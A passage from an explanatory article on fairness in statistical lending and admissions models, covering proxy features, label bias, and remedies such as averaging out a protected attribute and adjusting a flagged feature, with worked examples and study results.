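| Adult census, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
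| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| US employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

With strong proxies, a model can learn that favourable outcomes are rare in one group without changing its predictions for the other group. With weak proxies, it cannot separate the groups, so the false labels lower its predictions for everyone. In the employment data, the model also identified fewer favourable cases in the advantaged group. Removing proxies may therefore narrow the gap partly by spreading the error more evenly, which is fairer but does not improve the labels.

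Ceccon and colleagues also tested a common remedy, collecting more data on the disadvantaged group. Removing that group from the training data made little difference to the gap in most cases. The largest increase was for sex in the Adult data, from 8 points to 21. When 20% of the group's favourable labels were false, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight cases, though several of the differences were well within the variation between runs. Collecting more records of the same kind helps little if the labels are biased.

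These experiments treat the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for COMPAS, where the label is rearrest. To look for label bias without trusted labels, Ceccon and colleagues suggest checking whether a model is worse at ranking favourable cases above unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but it could also mean the features are less informative about that group.

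### Alternatives to removal

A lender can try to remove a feature's proxy effect while keeping the information it carries about repayment. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes proxy effects and predicts more accurately than a model without the contentious variables. The lender first estimates a model that includes A, so that A's effect is not attributed to the other features. When it makes predictions, it averages A out by giving every applicant the same value of A.

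Suppose that in the neighbourhood example, both group and area affect repayment. In area 1, 65% of group 1 and 45% of group 2 repay, and in area 2, 55% and 35% do. As before, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 live in area 1. A model that uses only area predicts repayment rates of 61% for area 1 and 39% for area 2. Of that 22-point difference, 12 points come from the areas' different mixes of groups. Averaging the two groups' rates equally within each area gives predictions of 55% and 45%, which leaves only the 10-point effect of area itself.

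If the bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, the average difference between the groups' predictions falls from about 13 points to 6. If it approves everyone above 50%, its decisions don't change, because area 1 is still above the cutoff and area 2 below it. Members of group 1 also repay more often than predicted, and members of group 2 less often, so the method would not fix the kind of miscalibration that Coots and colleagues found.

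Averaging A out would not help the university with the inflated test either. A linear model that includes A predicts ability as the score minus A. Averaging A out subtracts one half from every score instead, so applicants are ranked exactly as they are by the score alone. The gap stays at 50 points because the university needs to know an applicant's group to interpret the score.

Prince and Schwarcz list this approach as a possible regulation, under which firms would have to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. However, it requires data on A during training. *Race-Aware Algorithms* examines the unsettled question of whether using race to build a model is itself discrimination, even when the aim is to prevent bias.

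Sharma proposes altering a flagged feature. A simple version would cap the length of applicants' credit histories, so that very long ones no longer reveal who is older but short ones still differ. The general method trains a second model, the adjuster, which takes an applicant's other features as input and calculates a correction to add to the flagged one. Training reduces the largest group share at any point along the feature's range, while a penalty keeps the corrections small. The adjuster needs data on A only during training.

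In simulated data, every flagged feature passed Sharma's proxy test after adjustment. When the flagged features were strong predictors, including them unadjusted raised the lending model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051, and the adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of that gain. For weaker predictors, the adjusted versions kept 39% to 137% of the gain, but the gains were so small that these percentages mean little.

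Sharma also tried the method on census data from California, where low educational attainment was a proxy for belonging to "some other race". Removing education reduced the AUC of a model that predicts income from 0.896 to 0.887. The adjusted feature preserved between 51% and 89% of the AUC gained by including education, depending on the size of the correction allowed. Preserving 89% lowered the highest group share from 29% to 24%, while preserving 51% lowered it to 14%, close to the group's 12% share of the population. Adding random noise until the share fell to 15% eliminated the entire gain. But education counts as a proxy here only because Sharma used a Bayes factor of 3. With the factor of 19 used in the other tests, the threshold would have been a group share of about 72%.

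The more serious problem is that a model can undo the adjustment. The correction depends only on the applicant's other features, which the lending model also receives, so a flexible model could learn to calculate the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. The full set of inputs therefore carries exactly as much information about group as before, and the limit on disparity stays the same. This may partly explain why the adjusted features stay so predictive. Random noise avoids this problem because the model cannot calculate what was added.

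Sharma presents the method only as a way to reduce what a single feature reveals. The tests did not compare approval rates before and after adjustment, so they do not show whether adjusting a feature narrows the gap, widens it or has no effect.
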